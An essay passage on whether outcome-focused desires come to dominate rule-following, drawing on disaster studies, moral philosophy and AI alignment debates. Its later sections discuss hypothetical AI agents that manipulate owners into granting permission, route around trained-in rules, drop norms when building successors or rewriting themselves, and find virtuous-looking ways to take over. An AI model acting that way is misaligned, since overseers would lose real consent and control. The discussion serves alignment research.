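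Vaughan argues that these managers largely followed NASA's procedures for reviewing and recording risks, under pressures of money and time that everyone had come to take for granted. She rejects the view that they broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. But the amount of damage that counted as acceptable grew, so the norm "don't fly with an unacceptable risk" could remain just as binding while permitting more and more. Similarly, a model can have a stated rule against harm and still treat a weapon as too small to matter.

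Strict rule-following also played a part on the night before the launch. Engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's conventions required quantitative evidence, and the engineers' data on cold and seal damage were incomplete. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Demanding good evidence normally makes flying safer, but here it helped managers dismiss a correct warning.

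Challenger is therefore an imperfect example of a desired outcome overriding rules. The desire to launch probably influenced which risks people found acceptable, but they did not see themselves as choosing the launch over the rules.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) describes a clearer case of practice departing from rules. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an American radar plane responsible for tracking aircraft in the area did not intervene.

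Snook's explanation is practical drift, his term for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Planners had written the rules for situations in which all the units depended closely on one another. On most days the units didn't, and some of the rules seemed to create work for no benefit. The units gradually adopted practices that suited their own tasks. For example, under the orders, fighters were to check the zone before other aircraft entered, but helicopters routinely went in first. Inside the zone, the helicopters and fighters also used different radio frequencies.

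None of this caused an accident for about three years. But people in each unit still assumed that the others were following the original plan, so on the day of the shootdown the fighter pilots did not expect friendly helicopters to be there. They also could not hear the helicopters on the radio.

Long periods without an accident are weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. Suppose a shortcut saves an hour every working day and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster each day. Over 750 working days, or about three years, the chance of no disaster is 0.999^750, or about 47%. Nearly half of the units using it would have saved 750 hours and seen no reason to stop.

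### What people could see

The cases differ in what brought rewards or penalties and in which mistakes people noticed:

| Case | Rewards | Penalties | Easy to see | Hard to see | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balchen's application | A secure career | Blame for exceeding authority | An unlawful approval | The cost of a needless refusal | Toward the rule |
| Utility commissioners | A good reputation | Public criticism | Mistaken reviews | Mistaken inaction | Toward doing nothing |
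| Job referrals | A high count | Falling behind colleagues | The count | Neglected clients | Toward the measured result |
| Challenger | Launching on time | Delays | Earlier safe flights | The shrinking safety margin | Toward accepting more damage |
| Black Hawks | Easier daily work | Few before the accident | A unit's own tasks | Other units' shortcuts | Toward local practice |

The table's entries for Balchen are based on Merton's general account of official careers because the newspaper report doesn't discuss the officials' incentives. The table leaves out differences in people's training and beliefs.

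With those cautions, the cases fit the idea that surroundings determine the direction of drift. Officials tended toward caution where somebody could trace a mistake to their decision and a needless refusal brought them little trouble. People relaxed rules where following them was a daily burden and breaking them usually had no bad consequences. None of the cases requires us to assume that desires about outcomes have an intrinsic advantage.

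These cases can't show how often organizations drift in each direction. Scholars study Challenger because it ended in disaster, and Merton chose Balchen because officials treated him absurdly. Scholars are less likely to write about an organization that slowly drops a useless procedure without mishap, or one whose officials keep an irritating rule that turns out to prevent accidents.

### Is a blame-avoiding official a counterexample?

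An official who follows rules only to avoid blame wants to keep a job, a pension or a good name, which is a selfish desire but still an outcome-focused one. Such an official, like a model that has learned to avoid blame, isn't a counterexample to the claim that outcome-focused desires win. If the official once sincerely wanted to serve the public by the rules, and now follows them out of fear for their career, the case supports the claim.

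Leaver's evidence supports this interpretation of some bad official decisions, because the length of a commissioner's term affects their career without changing which decision is right. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, the sociologist Michel Crozier argues more broadly that Merton and his successors explained officials' conduct too much by feelings and too little by strategy. He points out that in Gouldner's research, supervisors and workers both used rules as bargaining tools, insisting on them or agreeing to ignore them as it suited their side.

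Officials can also use a rule to punish. DeHart-Davis describes research by Maynard-Moody and Musheno on police officers, teachers and counselors, who bent rules for people they thought worthy but rigidly applied the same kinds of rules to people they thought deserved no favors. Someone who saw only the rigid treatment might mistake the official for a ritualist.

But fear and strategy may not explain every rigid official. DeHart-Davis surveyed employees of four cities in the American Midwest and received 645 replies. Employees who were more committed to public service were less willing to bend rules, while employees of centralized workplaces, where power is concentrated at the top, were more willing. DeHart-Davis had predicted the opposite of both results, and had reasoned that centralization would make employees more afraid of the consequences of bending rules.

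Neither result is what we would expect if employees kept rules mainly out of fear, but the results don't establish that employees value rules for their own sake either. Someone committed to public service may believe the public is better off when officials apply rules evenly, and the receptionists' unequal treatment of clients gives some support to that belief. Also, the survey measured attitudes, and people may act differently when a rule keeps them from helping a client in trouble.

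Merton noticed that ritualists may claim their actions still serve a purpose, and thought that ritual had gone furthest when nobody bothered to make that claim. Its absence is a useful clue, but fearful officials can say "those are the rules" as easily as devoted ones. The earlier test, in which somebody else takes responsibility in writing, would be more informative. If the State Department had taken responsibility in writing for Balchen's approval, and the officials had still refused while agreeing that he had settled in America and that the approval was lawful, they would have been much better candidates for a real norm-following desire.

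### From an institution to a single mind

An organization can become more rigid without any of its members changing. In an office with three strict officials and seven flexible ones, replacing two of the flexible officials with strict ones makes half the office strict. A company can become less rigid in the same way, by hiring people who care mainly about sales.

Organizations recruit people and then change them. Oberfield (2010), in *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines*, studied police officers and welfare caseworkers as they settled into their jobs. Many came to see themselves as stricter or less strict rule-followers than before, and some influences within the organization were associated with the identities they developed. But those identities remained tied to the expectations they had brought with them. A survey of experienced officers could therefore overstate how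 much the job shaped their attitudes.

Merton treated the five responses in his 1938 scheme as ways of handling particular roles, so the same person might be a ritualist at the office but not at home. In his 1940 essay, he referred readers to the psychologist Gordon Allport for the process by which a means becomes a motive in its own right. Merton was studying the pressure that organizations put on their members, so he assumed that this process existed and did not test it.

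The Black Hawk case is even less like a single mind. The danger came from several small changes that people in different units made without knowing about one another's. No one person decided to abandon the plan, and no one had to stop wanting to follow it. A single agent that remembered all its shortcuts could not drift in quite that way, but a team of AI agents could if each one learned shortcuts and assumed the others were following the instructions.

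Institutional cases are better evidence about incentives than about desires. They can't show whether a person who wants equally to follow a rule and to achieve an outcome would continue to want both equally, because none of the researchers observed such a person for long enough.

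## Rule worship: when keeping a rule stops making sense

The officials who refused Balchen kept a residence rule in a case where it served no obvious purpose. Philosophers have argued about whether someone who cares about outcomes could ever have good reason to do that. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, Smart (1956) thought such a person had no good reason to keep a rule if they knew that breaking it would do more good. He called keeping it anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

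Smart was defending one form of utilitarianism, a consequentialist moral theory, against another. Extreme utilitarians, now usually called act utilitarians, judge each action by its own consequences and treat rules as rules of thumb. Restricted utilitarians, now called rule utilitarians, judge actions indirectly, by whether they follow rules chosen for their consequences.

Suppose following some rule gives the best results in 99% of cases. Smart agrees that people in a hurry, or likely to be biased, should follow it. But suppose someone has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust the calculation, and knows that this case belongs to the other 1%. Smart sees no reason for that person to keep the rule, because it was worth keeping only for the good it did, and here it does harm.

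### A secret promise

In Smart's main example, a man dying on a desert island asks his friend to make sure his fortune goes to a jockey club, and the friend promises. After being rescued, the friend realizes that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's faith in promises.

Breaking the promise still does some harm. The friend may become a slightly less reliable promise-keeper, and will feel uncomfortable lying about what the dying man wanted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital would do 100 units of good with the money, the club would do 10, and the harm amounts to 5. Breaking the promise then does a net 95 units of good, compared with 10 for keeping it. Smart concludes that the friend should give the money to the hospital.

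Smart adds that in practice he is "pretty sure" he would keep the promise himself, because of his moral habits. He also says that if somebody found out he had broken it, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, it would be rational for them to condemn him. Condemning people who break promises does good even when breaking a particular promise did good too. He would likewise praise a man who saved Hitler from drowning, since a disposition to rescue people usually has good results.

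So Smart doesn't object to firm dispositions, but he charges people with inconsistency if they keep a rule *because* it does good and still keep it where they know it doesn't. Someone who simply wants to keep promises, whatever the consequences, isn't inconsistent in this way. Smart accepts that people can have a favorable attitude to anything, "even to rules", but thinks that artificially produced attitudes of this kind smack of superstition. In *Utilitarianism For and Against*, he makes the same charge against some duty-based ethics, but attributes other conflicts with utilitarianism to principles of justice or fairness.

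A superstitious desire can still win. Someone who cares about both patients and promises, and over the years increasingly favors promises when the two conflict, is a counterexample to the universal form of consequentialist dominance, whether or not Smart would call them rational. But the friend on the island is imaginary, and Smart's prediction about his own conduct is only a guess. They show that such a person is conceivable, but they aren't evidence of how people usually change.

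### Rules that create the practice

A year before Smart's paper, Rawls (1955) defended a different view of promises in *Two Concepts of Rules*. He distinguished two views of rules. On the summary view, a rule records what has usually turned out best, and anyone may set it aside when a case looks unusual. On the practice view, rules create an activity that couldn't exist without them. A batter can argue that baseball would be better with four strikes, but can't ask for a fourth strike today on the grounds that it would be best on the whole.

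Rawls thinks promising is a practice of this second kind. People who promise give up the option of deciding later on general utilitarian grounds, so that others can make plans. If the friend explained that breaking the promise was "best on the whole", we would wonder whether they understood what a promise was. The practice does allow some excuses, including that the consequences of keeping the promise would have been extremely severe. Passing up a better use for the money presumably isn't severe enough.

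Rawls also considers a secret promise that a son makes to his dying father. Because he has promised, the son is not allowed to decide the case on its merits. He could still ask whether the practice of promising should let people break secret promises when that would do more good. He would find a good utilitarian reason against this exception, because people could then no longer ask for or give a kind of promise they often want.

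Rawls's argument explains why people who care about outcomes would want deathbed promises to be binding. It works less well against Smart, who could agree that the practice is valuable and still ask why the friend should keep the promise when breaking it would not damage the practice. But the argument does show that some of the good comes from the friend's unwillingness to recalculate. The dying man would have had little reason to ask for a promise from someone he expected to look for a better use of the money.

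### Excluding reasons instead of outweighing them

In the simple score for a mixed agent, a rule wins a conflict if its weight is large enough. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes another way in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999). He analyzes a rule as a reason to do something combined with an "exclusionary reason", which is a reason not to act on certain competing reasons.

Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, illustrates this with a promise to meet a friend for lunch. A neighbor is giving a delicious brunch at the same time. The brunch is a real reason not to go to lunch, but the promise excludes it. An elderly relative's urgent need for help, however, may defeat the promise.

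Suppose the promise counts for 3 points, the brunch for 5 and the relative's need for 50. Someone who only added up points would go to the brunch. Someone who followed Raz would go to the lunch, even if the brunch were worth 50 points, but might cancel for the relative. When a rule excludes some benefits, the *kind* of benefit matters, not only its size. An observer could therefore tell a rule that excludes one kind of benefit from a rule that merely has a large weight by gradually raising the value of that benefit, at least within the range tested.

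A person can exclude a reason from a decision and still care about it. In another of Heuer's examples, a parent promises to choose a school solely for the child's benefit. If the best school is distant and expensive, the parent pays the fees but still has reason to wish they were lower. If the best school turns out to be cheap and nearby, the parent is lucky. A rule-keeper can ignore a drawback when deciding and still be glad when it disappears, which is a sign that they still care about outcomes.

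One justification for intentionally ignoring good reasons is that deliberating takes time and effort and causes anxiety. Another is that reasoning less well by ordinary standards can sometimes get better results. Rocchè explores this idea in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making* by comparing Raz with Derek Parfit, who wrote about theories whose aims people achieve less well by pursuing them directly. Quigley objects that results don't justify being this strict about obeying the law, because an automatic habit of obeying the state, which a person could still override, would probably lead to better outcomes than excluding the competing reasons. If so, an outcome-focused person should obey readily but not unconditionally.

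### Why a rule has to give some wrong answers

A minimum driving age of sixteen is supposed to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless older drivers. An official could avoid these errors by judging whether each applicant would drive responsibly, but then the minimum age would play no part in the decision.

This is the central point of Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991). *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), which summarizes the book's argument, calls a rule "entrenched" if it gives people a reason to follow it even when doing so fails to serve its purpose. Otherwise the rule is "transparent", a rule of thumb that people look through to the purpose behind it. If officials may set a rule aside whenever its purpose favors doing something else, it isn't a rule for them at all. Some results that look silly are therefore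 part of having rules, and one such result doesn't show that the rule was a mistake.

Schauer defends entrenchment partly by counting errors. He asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten. In an invented breakdown of those figures, strictly following a rule gives the wrong answer in 6 of 1,000 cases. An official with discretion rightly makes exceptions in 5 of those 6, but also makes unjustified exceptions in 9 of the other 994, for a total of 1 + 9 = 10 mistakes. If all mistakes are equally bad, the strict rule is better whenever more than half of the exceptions would be wrong.

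In each of the 14 cases where this official made an exception, the exception seemed clearly justified. Smart's argument is about someone who *knows* that breaking the rule is better, and he allows people to stick to a rule if they distrust their own calculations. So he and Schauer could agree about the official, but they differ over whether people should remain free to make the calculation. Schauer thinks a decision-maker may reasonably give up that freedom in advance, for fear of underestimating their own chance of error.

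Rules also settle who gets to decide. Schauer says that even if Congress could improve the US Constitution by rewriting it, it wouldn't follow that Congress should have the power to do so. But he thinks rules have little or no role when one person both makes and applies them, as in the traditional debate about utilitarianism. He thereby concedes a good deal to Smart about the solitary friend with the secret promise.

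*The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) argues that no version of this defense completely answers the problem. A rule can be the best one to impose even when breaking it would be best in a particular case. It may even be right to punish people for breaking a good rule for good reasons, much as Smart would accept condemnation over the hospital money. Adding an exception for cases where the reasons for following the rule are outweighed doesn't solve this, because people would then be back to deciding each case on its merits.

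Alexander and Schauer expect people to find it hard to punish someone whose breach turned out well. If they are right, enforcement will tend to weaken after successful violations, which would push a community toward focusing on outcomes. To avoid this problem, Schauer considers punishing only breaches that turn out to be mistakes, but very severely. People facing such penalties would break the rule only when almost certain they were right, but like the blame-avoiding officials, they would not be rule worshippers.

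### How a consequentialist ends up with rules

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, described how concern for outcomes could lead a person to real attachment to rules. His book *Moral Thinking* (1981) distinguishes two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow general principles they learned growing up, such as "keep your promises", which they use when they have little time or incomplete information. At the critical level, they choose which principles to have. According to a review in the London Review of Books, Hare complains that many philosophers stop at the intuitive level and treat their moral feelings as the foundation of ethics. He thinks people can justify or criticize these principles only at the critical level.

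For a consequentialist, the route to rules runs as follows:

1. They notice that they often judge consequences badly, especially when they are rushed or have something to gain.
2. They work out which principles would do the most good if people generally held them.
3. They instill these principles in themselves and their children so firmly that breaking one feels wrong.
4. When a conflict case arises, the feeling usually keeps them from breaking the rule, even if breaking it would help.

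The feeling has to be strong because a weak one would give way to the first plausible excuse. Its strength doesn't show that the principle is correct. Hare (1999), in *Essays on bioethics*, traces moral intuitions to the principles held by the people who most influenced us, and says the important question is what our intuitions ought to be. He reserves critical thinking mainly for choosing principles, resolving conflicts between them, and handling cases so unusual that the principles may not fit.

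McDonough, in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, doubts that people can keep the two levels apart. Everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposes, so people will have to think critically all the time, and the answers will clash with convictions they hold strongly. Hare's method works only if people can question a conviction one day and rely on it the next. (Whether understanding a rule's purpose makes it more stable is a question about reflection.)

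### Defeat or instrument?

Hare's consequentialist ends up with a norm-following desire. If the person would still feel averse to breaking a promise when doing so clearly did more good, that feeling is more than a prediction about results, and the rule has gained weight in cases where the two conflict. But the person adopted the rule for its results and would replace it if another rule did better. The person therefore still chooses rules by their outcomes, even though those rules override concern for outcomes in many individual decisions.

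Firm rule-keeping does little to refute the claim that outcome-focused desires win, because a defender can say the agent keeps the rule as a means to an outcome. But the defender can then no longer predict that agents who care about both rules and outcomes will break rules more and more often. If outcome-focused desires can win by making an agent keep rules strictly, an observer can't tell which desires are winning from how often the agent follows the rules.

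A person may also follow a rule that somebody else chose for its outcomes. A parent may do all the critical thinking and pass on only the principle. The child then keeps promises because breaking them feels wrong, and may never have connected promises with their benefits. Something similar holds between Schauer's designer of institutions and the officials who apply the rules. In both cases, one person's concern for outcomes explains why another person has the rule, but does not motivate that other person to keep it.

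Whether a rule would still be useful to a more capable agent depends on why it was useful before. Hare imagines an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who would have no need of intuitive principles. Rules that only guard against mistakes should therefore become less useful as judgment improves. But a dying man who asks a friend for a promise wants one he can count on. If the friend will decide whether to keep it by calculating the outcomes, calculating them perfectly may make the promise no more useful to him. An agent that cares about outcomes could have a lasting reason to bind itself in such cases.

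### Telling firmness from rigidity

Keeping a rule is justified firmness if the policy of keeping it does better overall than the available alternatives, including making exceptions, even if some individual results are bad. An agent that stays rigid after this justification is gone may have stopped caring about the outcome, as Merton's ritualists did. It may also still care about the outcome but care more about the rule, which would be stronger evidence against the claim that outcome-focused desires win. Or it may simply not have noticed the change.

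A single refusal to make an exception can't show whether an agent is a firm consequentialist or a rule worshipper, because both would refuse. Researchers would need to change how well the *whole rule* works, tell the agent about the change, and see whether it still follows the rule.

Smart's comparison of moral rules with a nautical almanac can serve as a model. Suppose an almanac gives the wrong position 1% of the time, while sailors' own calculations are wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, then in 10,000 readings the almanac will be wrong and the calculation right about 95 times, and the reverse will happen about 495 times. When the two disagree, sailors who care only about their position should trust the almanac. If a better method cuts calculation errors to 0.1%, the almanac alone will be wrong about 100 times and the calculation alone about 10 times, so the same sailors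 should trust their calculations instead.

Sailors who kept trusting the almanac after seeing this record would have lost their original justification for doing so. Smart imagines a crew so devoted to their almanac that they throw overboard anyone who mentions direct calculation. Their hostility suggests that they don't follow the almanac just for its results, since people who did would want to know how often it fails. Willingness to break a rule in an emergency is weaker evidence about why someone follows it. Rawls, Raz and Schauer all leave room for rules to give way, but a norm-following desire of limited strength would also give way if enough were at stake.

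Strong feelings will probably fade more slowly than beliefs change, so it would be a mistake to test people only right after they learn that a rule has stopped working. Their choices for others may be more revealing. If people still feel guilty about breaking an obsolete rule, but vote to repeal it and don't teach it to their children, they are letting outcomes decide which rules to have. Someone who agrees that the rule no longer does any good and has nothing to fear from dropping it, but still teaches it, is much closer to Smart's rule worshipper.

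## Whether reflection and building successors favor outcome-focused desires

People who teach their children a useless rule want the children to follow it too. Many rules don't come with a desire that others follow them. A desire about one's own conduct gives no obvious reason to care how anyone else behaves, including an agent one builds. The strongest argument that outcome-focused desires have an advantage regardless of what training rewards rests on this point.

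Gillen argues in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that an AI that wants more people to live will build a successor that wants the same, because such a successor will save more of them. An AI that objects only to murdering people itself would need some further reason to give its successor the same objection, since the successor's murders would not be its own. Gillen compares this objection to disgust at picking up insects. People may not want to lose that disgust but still be happy to hire someone, or build something, to pick up the insects for them.

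### Why the rule's weight drops out

A strong commitment to the rule doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent scores plans by

*a* × (net lives saved) − *b* × (killings it commits itself),

and expects its successor to face a case where killing one person saves five. A successor without the rule would save a net four lives and add 4*a* to the score. One with the rule would add nothing. Because *b* doesn't enter the comparison, the agent prefers the unrestrained successor even if *b* is a million times *a*. Yet in its own conflict cases the same agent would never kill.

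The usual definition of a moral constraint allows for this. Portmore, a moral philosopher, says that a moral view includes a constraint against a type of act if it forbids that act even when it would prevent two or more others from each doing something comparable. So a person with a constraint against killing isn't necessarily trying to minimize the number of killings. Portmore argues that consequentialists can accommodate constraints if they let each agent rank outcomes differently. For example, an agent could give an especially low rank to worlds in which *it* has killed. But relabeling the constraint as a desire about outcomes doesn't help the constraint carry over, because the desire still refers to one particular agent.

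Self-modification raises the same issue. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that an agent with a prohibition on lying may refuse to lie now even if this will cause it to tell five lies later. Because the rule applies only to the agent's current act, it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from rewriting its desires tonight so that it lies tomorrow. A desire about outcomes does bear on that decision, since tomorrow's lies will have consequences.

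Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* gives a further reason for Gillen's view that pursuing different goals in different contexts is unstable. An agent that switches between two sets of preferences has a reason, while using the first, to rewrite itself to always use it. If both sets concern the future, neither has an advantage, because the agent has just as much reason to make the second permanent while using that one. A set that concerns the future has an advantage only if the other concerns nothing but present conduct.

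### Wanting others to keep the rule

Moral philosophers similarly ask whether someone who keeps a constraint should want others to keep it. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, Richard Chappell distinguishes two answers that deontologists, who believe in duties that hold whatever the consequences, could give. "Robust" deontologists oppose violations no matter who commits them. "Quiet" deontologists keep the constraint themselves but hope that everyone else will do whatever brings about the most good.

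Chappell argues that the robust view contradicts itself. The steps are easier to follow with invented scores, on which each murder makes the world one point worse:

1. Five murders score −5, and six score −6.
2. An agent could kill one person to prevent the five murders. Robust deontologists prefer that it didn't, so they must score this below −5.
3. Suppose the agent kills the one anyway. Everyone should now care more about whether the other five survive than about preventing a single murder. Killing the one and *failing* to save the five must therefore be more than a point worse, which puts it below −6.
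4. But the failed attempt leaves six people murdered, which is no worse than any other six murders, so it can't score below −6.

A robust deontologist could avoid this argument by saying that killing someone in a failed attempt to save five is worse than an ordinary murder, but that is hard to believe. Chappell reports that almost every deontologist who commented on the paper behind the argument accepted the quiet view.

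*Deontologists shouldn't vote*, also by Chappell, applies the quiet view to a machine. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a robot pushes a man in front of it. One utilitarian and several quiet deontologists control the robot by majority vote. Chappell thinks the deontologists should abstain. Voting to push might make them complicit, but they want the robot to push, so they have no reason to vote against it.

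A quiet deontologist who designs a successor can't abstain in quite this way, because someone has to decide what the successor will value. Deliberately making the successor willing to kill might count as complicity, but leaving killing unmentioned might not. A norm could then disappear between generations without any agent having broken it.

Chappell's argument concerns what people can consistently want, which may differ from what they do want. Chappell complains that many deontologists campaign against consequentialism, although on the quiet view they should be glad to see others act on it. If Chappell is right about this, people often want others to share their norms even when their own theory gives them no reason to want this.

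### Norms that cover what one builds

One of Byrnes's two replies to Gillen is that a desire that doesn't refer to a particular agent need not be only about the distant future. For example, an AI that wants humans to remain in control throughout would want its successors to keep them in control too. Gillen agrees that such desires carry over to successors, but counts them as consequentialist. These desires could make AI safer, but the reply doesn't show that rules about only the agent's own conduct would also carry over.

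The other reply is that an agent is partly responsible for what its successor does. Someone who builds a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. In the formula above, this would mean counting each killing by the successor as some fraction *k* of a killing by the agent itself. The agent then prefers a successor with the rule whenever *kb* is greater than 4*a*, so the rule's weight again affects which successor it prefers.

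Much depends on how the agent counts killings by its successor. If it treats building a successor that kills as one wrong with a fixed penalty, a successor that will face 1,000 such cases offers a gain of 4,000*a* against that single penalty. If it counts every killing by the successor, the penalty grows as fast as the gain, but an agent that counts killings by others has something close to a desire about outcomes. Byrnes admits that the idea of responsibility may have loopholes or may not survive careful philosophical thought, and wonders whether wanting to be a good friend is really wanting the friend to thrive continuously. Gillen thinks responsibility could provide a lot of stability, but that the versions with fewer loopholes look more like goals about consequences.

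Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, rejects the comparison between integrity and disgust, because disgust is an urge that people needn't endorse, whereas people who value integrity usually endorse it. Greenblatt imagines a developer who asks an AI with integrity to build a successor that also has integrity, and to say so if it wouldn't really try. Such an AI would either try to pass its integrity on or admit that it wouldn't, because quietly leaving it out would be dishonest.

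Greenblatt would pass on to a successor every norm he endorses on reflection, and he finds it bizarre to keep a norm when modifying oneself but not when building a successor. "What is your future self if not a successor?" he asks. Gillen had already used this similarity between future selves and successors to argue that self-modification threatens norms as much as building successors does, while Greenblatt uses it to argue that a norm that survives one should survive the other. We can't tell from this similarity which of them is right, because it leaves open whether a given agent's norms cover its own future conduct.

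Gillen accepts that the AI in Greenblatt's example would pass on its integrity, but thinks the example assumes the hard part, which is getting an AI that wants to do what its developer intends. Nobody knows how to install that desire so that it lasts as the AI becomes more intelligent and gains more options. Greenblatt is more hopeful about testing. He thinks an AI that isn't scheming and behaves well in careful tests probably has roughly the norms its developers wanted, although he still sees a substantial chance of catastrophe.

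### Tests on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen examines whether developers can test for lasting norms, in response to a hopeful idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano, quoted in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, expects agents in general to build agents that share their own preferences. On his view, a *corrigible* agent, which accepts correction from its overseer, would instead prefer to build agents that share the overseer's preferences. Even a flawed version would know that the overseer wants the flaws fixed, so later generations should improve and strengthen the norm of deferring to the overseer.

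Gillen compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that their ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak they see on the lake and still learn little about how the ship will handle the storm. For an AI, the storm comes after it has helped run ten large research projects, designed improvements to itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen lists hidden flaws that could appear then. One is reliance on habit-like rules, which keep a person's behavior looking good to parents and teachers but stop working once the person examines them and decides when they are worth following. Another is the habit of seeking approval from an imagined overseer, who becomes easy to fool as the person grows cleverer.

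This is a reason to expect reflection to weaken some norms, but it applies to other desires too. The same list includes ambitions that people discover only when they think about what they would do in better circumstances. Gillen concludes that corrigibility will almost certainly not survive such changes if developers rely on trial and error. Gillen reached this estimate by imagining design flaws that tests would miss, and acknowledges that looking for such flaws could exaggerate the risk.

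### Is integrity really about outcomes?

Gillen also questions whether integrity, honesty and loyalty are norm-following desires. In Gillen's own case, they consist partly of questions about other people, such as whether someone ends up better off by their own standards. The rest is soft rules, such as not crossing privacy boundaries to get information somebody might not want to share. These rules guard against rationalizing a harmful plan, and the plans they exclude would nearly always have bad consequences anyway. This closely resembles Hare's two levels of moral thinking.

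If most people's integrity works this way, they want others to have it because it does good, and Greenblatt's willingness to pass on his norms is no evidence that rules valued for themselves carry over to successors. But this is one person's account of their own motives, and part of it fits the outcome-focused explanation badly. Gillen also asks whether people understand what Gillen is doing and why. Someone who insists on being understood even when a misunderstanding would leave the other person better off is not just promoting that person's welfare.

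### Choosing among permitted actions

An agent may keep its rules, and even pass them on to its successors, but still get nearly everything it wants. Tyre once predicted that the outcome-focused parts of an agent would "basically route around" any rules that developers trained in. His example was a personal assistant AI that must ask its owner's permission before doing anything unusual. It always asks, but it is extremely persuasive, and it picks the one way of asking, out of a thousand, that is most likely to get it what it wants.

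As an invented example, suppose the owner would agree 40% of the time after a plain description of the plan and 99% of the time after the most persuasive one. The assistant follows the rule either way, so the rule gives it no reason to prefer the plain description. Its desire for the outcome leads it to choose the persuasive one, and the owner's permission no longer protects the owner much.

Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor", and it gets worse as an agent gains more options. If a rule has a 99% chance of blocking each harmful route to a goal, independently of the others, an agent that knows 10 routes has about a 10% chance of finding one open, and an agent that knows 1,000 is almost certain to find one. Independence is a better assumption for a list of forbidden acts than for a rule against anything with a certain feature, because such a rule might block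 nearly all the routes at once.

Gillen thinks an agent can do this search without being reluctant to follow the rule. An agent that enthusiastically wants to keep a rule and also wants other things will look for plans that satisfy all its desires. An observer might call some of those plans loopholes, but the agent sees them as clever plans. This kind of dominance would be hard to detect by counting broken rules, because the agent finds ways to avoid conflicts between the rule and its other desires.

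Nearly three years later, Tyre no longer accepted this argument. It depended on a rule being either simple and fixed, and so easy to get around, or a dangerous goal that the agent maximizes. Tyre now thinks a rule can be neither, because an agent can use its intelligence to judge whether a new plan violates the *spirit* of the rule. People can be committed to honesty without trying to arrange the world so that they are as honest as possible, and Tyre thinks AIs could be too, at least at around human levels of ability.

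Tyre still has three worries:

- Developers will probably train agents hard on simple objectives such as profit, which may distort their norms.
- Some norms are hard to define for a very capable AI. It is unclear what deferring to people would even mean if the AI could get them to choose anything.
- An agent's idea of honesty may have odd gaps. A plan that any outsider would call dishonest might seem fine to the agent, and such plans could become common if they work well.

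The second and third worries are versions of the loophole problem. But Tyre thinks the first, which concerns the training signal, may be the biggest. So on his new view, much of the expected danger comes from what developers reward rather than from an intrinsic advantage of outcome-focused desires.

### Rules whose purpose the agent understands

One commenter replied to Tyre that following the spirit of a rule means understanding why people made it, which is already a kind of consequentialist thinking. The commenter suggested that an agent is more likely to keep respecting a rule through self-improvement if it understands how the rule makes the world better.

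*What Deontological Bars?* gives an example of such a rule: people shouldn't assassinate democratically elected leaders, even very bad ones. For any leader, some gun owner believes that the leader's policies will kill thousands. If people acted on such beliefs, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would collapse or become a police state. This reason doesn't depend on who the assassin is. An assassination by an AI's successor would undermine the rule as much as one by the AI itself, so an AI that accepted the reason would want its successor to keep the rule.

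Understanding a rule's purpose therefore helps the rule carry over, but it also shows the agent where the rule might fail to serve that purpose. In Smart's desert-island example, the person who made the promise could know what promises are for and still treat a secret one as an exception. Gillen's essay similarly argues that rule utilitarians would do better to judge each act by its results if they fully trusted their own beliefs and decisions. To stay committed to rules, they must never become confident in certain parts of their reasoning, however much they learn elsewhere. Gillen considers this possible in principle but very difficult to engineer.

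Reflection can also lead an outcome-focused agent to adopt a norm. Suppose one surgeon would never kill a patient to save several others, while another refrains only because he expects that doing so would work out badly. If patients can tell the difference, many would trust the first surgeon more, and a trusted surgeon can save more lives. A surgeon who cared only about saving lives might then want to become someone with a real aversion to killing patients. The same could hold for AIs whose motives others can partly see. The agent would adopt the norm for its results, but would have to value it for its own sake to earn the trust. If nobody can tell whether the aversion is real, this advantage disappears, because pretending works equally well.

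### Why safety may depend on rejecting actions

Carlsmith bases a good deal of hope on norm-following desires. In Carlsmith's view, developers need AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. They don't need an AI whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue without limit, which Carlsmith accepts may require getting its values exactly right. Carlsmith thinks the safety of instruction-following AIs will rest largely on motives that apply to actions themselves rather than to their outcomes, and expects these motives to leave more room for error.

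Rejecting an action is more like recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph than like drawing the most catlike image possible. An image classifier with a slightly odd concept of a cat still gets most photographs right, but it could be badly wrong about an image designed to maximize that concept. Similarly, an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might reject the same dangerous lies as an honest person. Carlsmith thinks of honesty as a filter. Honest people rule out dishonest options and choose among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing they could do.

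The search for loopholes also happens in that last step, a difficulty Carlsmith recognizes. Even an AI with ideal human virtues might find a virtuous-looking way to take over if enough routes were available. Making prohibitions absolute creates another problem, because an AI might then obsess over the slightest chance that something it said would count as a lie. Carlsmith therefore favors rules with limited weight, enough to outweigh the AI's reasons for seeking power but not so much that the AI becomes useless.

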